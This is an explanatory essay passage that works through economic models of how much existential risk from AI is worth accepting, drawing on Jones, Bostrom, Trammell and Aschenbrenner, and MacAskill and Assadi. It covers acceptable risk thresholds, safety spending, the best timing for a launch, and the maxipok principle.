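The example simply assumes how much better the technology makes life. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) instead derives the benefit from what people will pay for consumption and for safety. Society can carry on as it is, with utility u(now), or adopt AI. Adoption brings extinction with probability δ, and a richer life with utility u(later) otherwise. With extinction at 0, adoption is better when

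(1 − δ) × u(later) > u(now),

so the highest acceptable one-off risk is

δ* = 1 − u(now)/u(later).

Population size and the discount rate cancel out of this simple version, because they multiply both utilities.

Jones, an economist at Stanford, starts from a value of about $10 million for the life of a 40-year-old American with 40 years left. That is $250,000 a year, or roughly six times average yearly consumption. If consumption today is set to 1, the utility of being alive today must be 6 units above that of death. The rest of the calculation depends on the curvature of utility, also called risk aversion.

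| Curvature | Yearly utility | Utility at ten times today's consumption | Acceptable risk for a tenfold rise | Acceptable risk for infinite consumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (logarithmic) | 6 + ln c | 8.30 | 28% | Anything below 100% |
| 2 | 7 − 1/c | 6.90 | 13% | 14% |
| 3 | 6.5 − 1/(2c²) | 6.495 | 8% | 8% |

With logarithmic utility, every tenfold rise in consumption adds 2.3 units of utility, so a large enough rise justifies almost any risk. With a curvature of 2, utility can never exceed 7, however rich people become. Someone whose utility is already 6 could therefore gain at most 1 more unit from higher consumption but would lose all 6 in an extinction.

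The acceptable risk also depends on the value placed on life. For a tenfold rise at a curvature of 2, it is 18% if a year of life is worth four years' consumption and 7% if a year is worth twelve.

Jones also considers an AI that society can switch off. Each year of use brings 10% growth and a 1% chance of extinction. Society should stop once a year of life is worth ten years' consumption, because the expected loss from another year of use then equals the gain. With logarithmic utility, society reaches that point after 40 years. People are then 55 times richer if humanity has survived, but the total risk of extinction is about one in three. With a curvature of 2, society stops after four and a half years, when people are 57% richer and the total risk is 4%. If the yearly risk is 2%, society should stop once a year of life is worth five years' consumption. It is already worth six, so society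 shouldn't start, even with logarithmic utility.

The acceptable one-off risks are lower in Jones's fuller model, where consumption grows by 2% a year without AI.

| Curvature | AI raises growth to 10% | AI also halves the death rate | Infinite consumption at once, death rate unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 27% | 2.6% |

At a curvature of 2, even infinite consumption justifies a risk of only 7.1%, half the 14% in the simple model. Ordinary growth without AI would also make people rich eventually, and it provides about half the gain in discounted utility.

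Longer lives have a much larger effect because the ceiling on utility doesn't limit their value. Jones discounts the future at 1% a year plus the death rate, which AI lowers from 1% to 0.5%. The total rate therefore falls from 2% to 1.5%, which would justify accepting an existential risk of up to 1 − 1.5/2 = 25%, even without any gain in consumption.

When Jones makes the planner far more patient, the total rate is 0.55% a year without AI and 0.05% with it, so the same arithmetic gives an acceptable risk of about 91%. Much of this result comes from population growth. Jones holds the birth rate fixed, so lower mortality makes the population grow faster forever, and his planner adds up everyone's welfare. With a fixed number of births each year and no discounting, he finds that doubling the length of life would justify a risk of up to 50%. If AI doesn't extend lives, a more patient planner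 accepts less risk, because they place more value on the future that extinction would destroy.

These limits compare developing AI today with never developing it, so they don't show that a planner should develop it now. Jones acknowledges this, saying that it may be best to delay until the risk is lower. A planner willing to accept a 29% risk should still wait if a short delay would cut the risk from 10% to 4% with little loss. *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'* (Houlden, 2024) added pauses to Jones's model. In August 2025, Houlden reported an error in the code for the pauses. In the corrected version, pausing is the best choice in some cases.

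Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, also found that a planner accepts very little risk when the curvature of utility is above 1 and much more when it is below 1. Most economists use values above 1 for consumption, which favours caution unless AI also saves lives.

### Paying for safety

A planner can also try to reduce the risk by spending more on safety. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, assumes that AI will arrive and asks what share of GDP people should spend to make it less dangerous. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year of American GDP per head. How much of that people should spend depends on how much the spending reduces the risk.

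In the baseline case, the risk is 1% within ten years, and spending can remove at most half of it. Spending one year's entire GDP would remove half of that removable part. If only people alive today count, the best plan is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. Adding one future generation as large as the present one raises the share to 29.5%.

Nobody knows how well safety spending works, so Jones ran ten million simulations with a wide range of assumptions. The optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP across the runs. But in a third of them it was zero, because the risk was tiny or spending did little to reduce it. The average therefore supports spending a lot only if someone can find projects that reduce the risk.

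In slides from May 2026, *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) calls spending $100 billion, about a third of 1% of US GDP, easy to justify. He also expects the benefits of AI to come slowly, because production is a chain of tasks and the ones that machines can't yet do hold back the rest. Software makes up 2% of GDP, so even an infinite amount of it would make the country only about 2% richer. The harms may come sooner, because damage to one link can halt the whole chain, for example if someone uses AI to hack the financial system.

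The case for caution is stronger if AI's benefits arrive slowly. At a curvature of 2, the acceptable risk in Jones's fuller model falls from 4.9% to 2.5% if AI raises growth to 4% instead of 10%. The pace of the benefits is uncertain. According to Princeton University's summary of a talk on work by Jones and Christopher Tonetti, explosive growth is about 75 years away. In another set of their simulations, where machines improve at the pace of computer chips in every task, growth accelerates within a few decades.

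### The best date for people alive today

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considers only people who already exist, and argues that they should accept high risks to get superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He compares it to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. People now have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, they would live for about 1,400 years, so launching it immediately raises life expectancy whenever

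(1 − risk) × 1,400 > 40,

which allows a risk of up to 97%. If the technology added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

Bostrom then lets the planner wait while safety improves. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate before launch (1/40, or 2.5%), m₁ the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400), and r the rate at which research reduces the launch risk. Life expectancy is highest if the planner launches as soon as the risk is no higher than

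(m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r).

If research lowers the risk by 10% a year, this limit is about 19%. Above it, an extra year of research saves more expected life than the people who die during that year would have gained from the technology. The best delay is longer when people discount future years.

| Risk today | Yearly fall in the risk | Best delay without discounting | Best delay at a 3% discount rate |
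|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | 10% | 9.4 years | 11.3 years |
| 50% | 1% | None | 29 years |

Discounting has a large effect because most of the benefit is centuries away. At a discount rate of 3% a year, the limit for an immediate launch with no option to wait falls from 97% to 44%. If life after the launch is also twice as good, the limit rises to about 72%.

In another version, safety improves fastest just after AGI becomes available, when researchers can test the real system. Bostrom therefore favours moving quickly to AGI and then pausing for months or a few years before full deployment. He would also have the system launched early if it keeps passing tests and later if it keeps failing them.

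People who are old, sick or poor have less to lose and less time to wait, so a planner who gives them priority would launch the technology earlier. Bostrom also warns that a badly run pause could move development into secret or military programmes, or turn into a permanent ban. He therefore doesn't treat his models as a policy recommendation.

In the example of the 10% risk, research lowers the risk by about 8.8% a year. Bostrom's method then puts the limit for launching at 21%, so he would launch at once. With the same pace of research, the planner who cared only about humanity's survival waited until the risk was 2.1%. The limits differ because each year about 2.5% of people die, while humanity as a whole faces a background risk of only 0.2%.

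On his assumptions, launching now gives each living person an expected 0.90 × 1,400 = 1,260 years of life. Waiting ten years gives about 1,035, including the years lived before the launch. Waiting therefore reduces each person's expected life by about 225 years and raises humanity's chance of survival by 4.1 percentage points. The loss and the gain balance if the survival of later generations is worth 225/0.041, or about 5,500, years of life for each person alive today. Someone who gives those generations full weight, and expects their years of life to total more than this, should wait.

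Bostrom deliberately leaves this consideration out. He notes that he showed in 2003 that very long delays can be worthwhile for humanity as a whole if they reduce existential risk. In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström nevertheless read Bostrom's 2026 paper, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, as a case for accelerating AI, a position Häggström calls abhorrent in present circumstances. A commenter on the forum LessWrong said the paper's calculation leaves out almost every moral and practical problem, but expected people to quote it in favour of acceleration anyway. Bostrom replied that the interests of existing people may be one part of a sound overall view, and so are worth studying separately.

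That is a fair defence of the model, but existing people also care about more than their own life expectancy. Many want their children to have good lives or humanity to continue. The calculation also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as exactly as bad as the certain death of 10% of people, since each person's risk is the same. Jones makes the same assumption in his model and notes that many people see extinction as worse, which would lower the acceptable risk.

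### Getting through a dangerous period sooner

Bostrom's planner hurries because people die while they wait. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, argue that faster progress can also protect humanity as a whole. If dangerous technology already exists, stopping progress leaves humanity exposed to it indefinitely. Many earlier models leave out this risk by treating a world without further progress as perfectly safe.

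State risk comes from remaining at a given level of technology, while transition risk comes from moving to a new one. Nuclear arsenals create a state risk for as long as they exist, and an untested technology may create a transition risk when someone first uses it. Faster progress reduces total state risk by shortening the time spent at each level. If humanity takes a century to get past a stage with a 0.5% risk of extinction each year, its chance of extinction during that stage is 39%. At twice the speed and the same annual risk, the stage lasts fifty years and the chance is 22%.

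Transition risk can limit the best speed. If moving faster leaves less time for testing, the risk of each step may rise. In the same example, let s be the speed relative to normal, and let hurried steps add 0.1 × s to the total hazard. The total is then

0.5/s + 0.1 × s,

and the chance of survival is e raised to minus this total. Survival is 55% at normal speed and about 64% at 2.2 times normal speed, the safest choice. At ten times normal speed it is only 35%.

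Trammell and Aschenbrenner also argue that richer societies will pay more for safety, which fits Hall and Jones's result that the value of life grows faster than income. Risk may therefore follow a Kuznets curve, rising while a society is poor and inventive, then falling as it becomes rich and cautious. Faster growth would make the safer period arrive sooner.

Aschenbrenner set out this curve in a 2020 working paper. *Summary: High risk, low reward* reports the philosopher David Thorstad's objection that the 2020 model treats consumption as the source of danger, when technology is a more plausible source. The newer argument about time spent at each level doesn't need to assume that consumption is the source, because it ties the danger directly to technology.

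In a 2019 forum discussion of an early draft of that working paper, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, another critic objected that rich countries may still build dangerous weapons because they fear their rivals. More wealth wouldn't end that fear. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept in their 2024 version that faster progress can raise total risk if policy fails badly enough, or if acceleration itself adds to the danger. A race between developers could create both conditions.

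Their result doesn't settle the choice between developing now and waiting ten years, because it concerns faster progress in every field, including safety research. The planner in the example delays only one technology while safety research continues. Delay still leaves humanity exposed to a state risk, but in the example that risk is only 0.2% a year, well below the 0.64% at which developing now would become safer.

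### Survival first for humanity

Bostrom's older rule of thumb, "maxipok", is to maximise the probability of an acceptable outcome for humanity. An outcome is acceptable if it avoids existential catastrophe, which includes extinction and any other permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. Maxipok applies the survival-first rule to humanity. Under maxipok, waiting is the better choice in the example, however much the delay harms people alive today, because it raises the probability of an acceptable outcome from 0.90 to 0.941.

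The usual argument for maxipok relies on the future being very long, so that small changes in the chance of survival outweigh a few years of delay. It doesn't treat extinction as infinitely bad. If all futures in which humanity survives are also about equally good, a policy's expected value is its chance of survival multiplied by that common value, so the policy with the highest chance of survival also has the highest expected value.

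MacAskill and Assadi (2026), in *Beyond Existential Risk*, reject the assumption that likely futures are either close to worthless or close to the best possible. In Forethought's *Against Maxipok*, a summary of the paper, they argue that values, institutions and the distribution of power could become locked in during the coming century. People may be able to affect whether this happens, when it happens, and what gets locked in. By doing so, they could make the long-term future much better without changing the chance of extinction.

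Suppose that humanity has a 90% chance of survival and that surviving futures are worth 40 on average, on a scale where extinction is worth 0 and the best possible future is worth 100. One policy raises the chance of survival to 91%, which increases expected value from 36 to 36.4. Another leaves the chance of survival at 90% but raises the average value of surviving futures to 44, which increases expected value to 39.6. Someone who follows maxipok and counts every surviving future as acceptable would choose the first policy, although the second increases expected value nine times as much.

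A commenter on *Against Maxipok* replied that the worst kinds of lock-in are already existential catastrophes, so following maxipok would mean trying to prevent any set of values that permanently limits humanity to less than a tenth of what it could have achieved. The commenter accepted some exceptions, such as a universe divided equally between a civilisation that uses its half well and one that doesn't, but thought the rule could still guide many decisions. The commenter also objected that MacAskill and Assadi attack a sharper version of the principle than the one Bostrom proposed.

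The reply answers the examples of terrible lock-in, but it makes maxipok depend on where "acceptable" begins. Suppose the line is at 10% of the value of the best possible future. One policy guarantees a future worth 20%. Another has a 95% chance of the best future and a 5% chance of one worth only 5%. Maxipok favors the first policy because it is certain to clear the line, even though the second has an expected value of about 95%. Moving the line up to 50% reverses the choice. The rule is a reasonable rough guide when few likely futures fall between very bad and very good, but MacAskill and Assadi dispute that so few do.

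The best time to develop the technology can also depend on differences between the futures in which humanity survives. If a long future counts, losing ten years of benefits is trivial, but the delay may change who controls the technology and how they use it. With extinction valued at 0, waiting loses its advantage if it makes the futures in which humanity survives more than 4.4% worse on average, for example because a more oppressive government takes the lead. The case for waiting is stronger if people can use the extra time to build better institutions.
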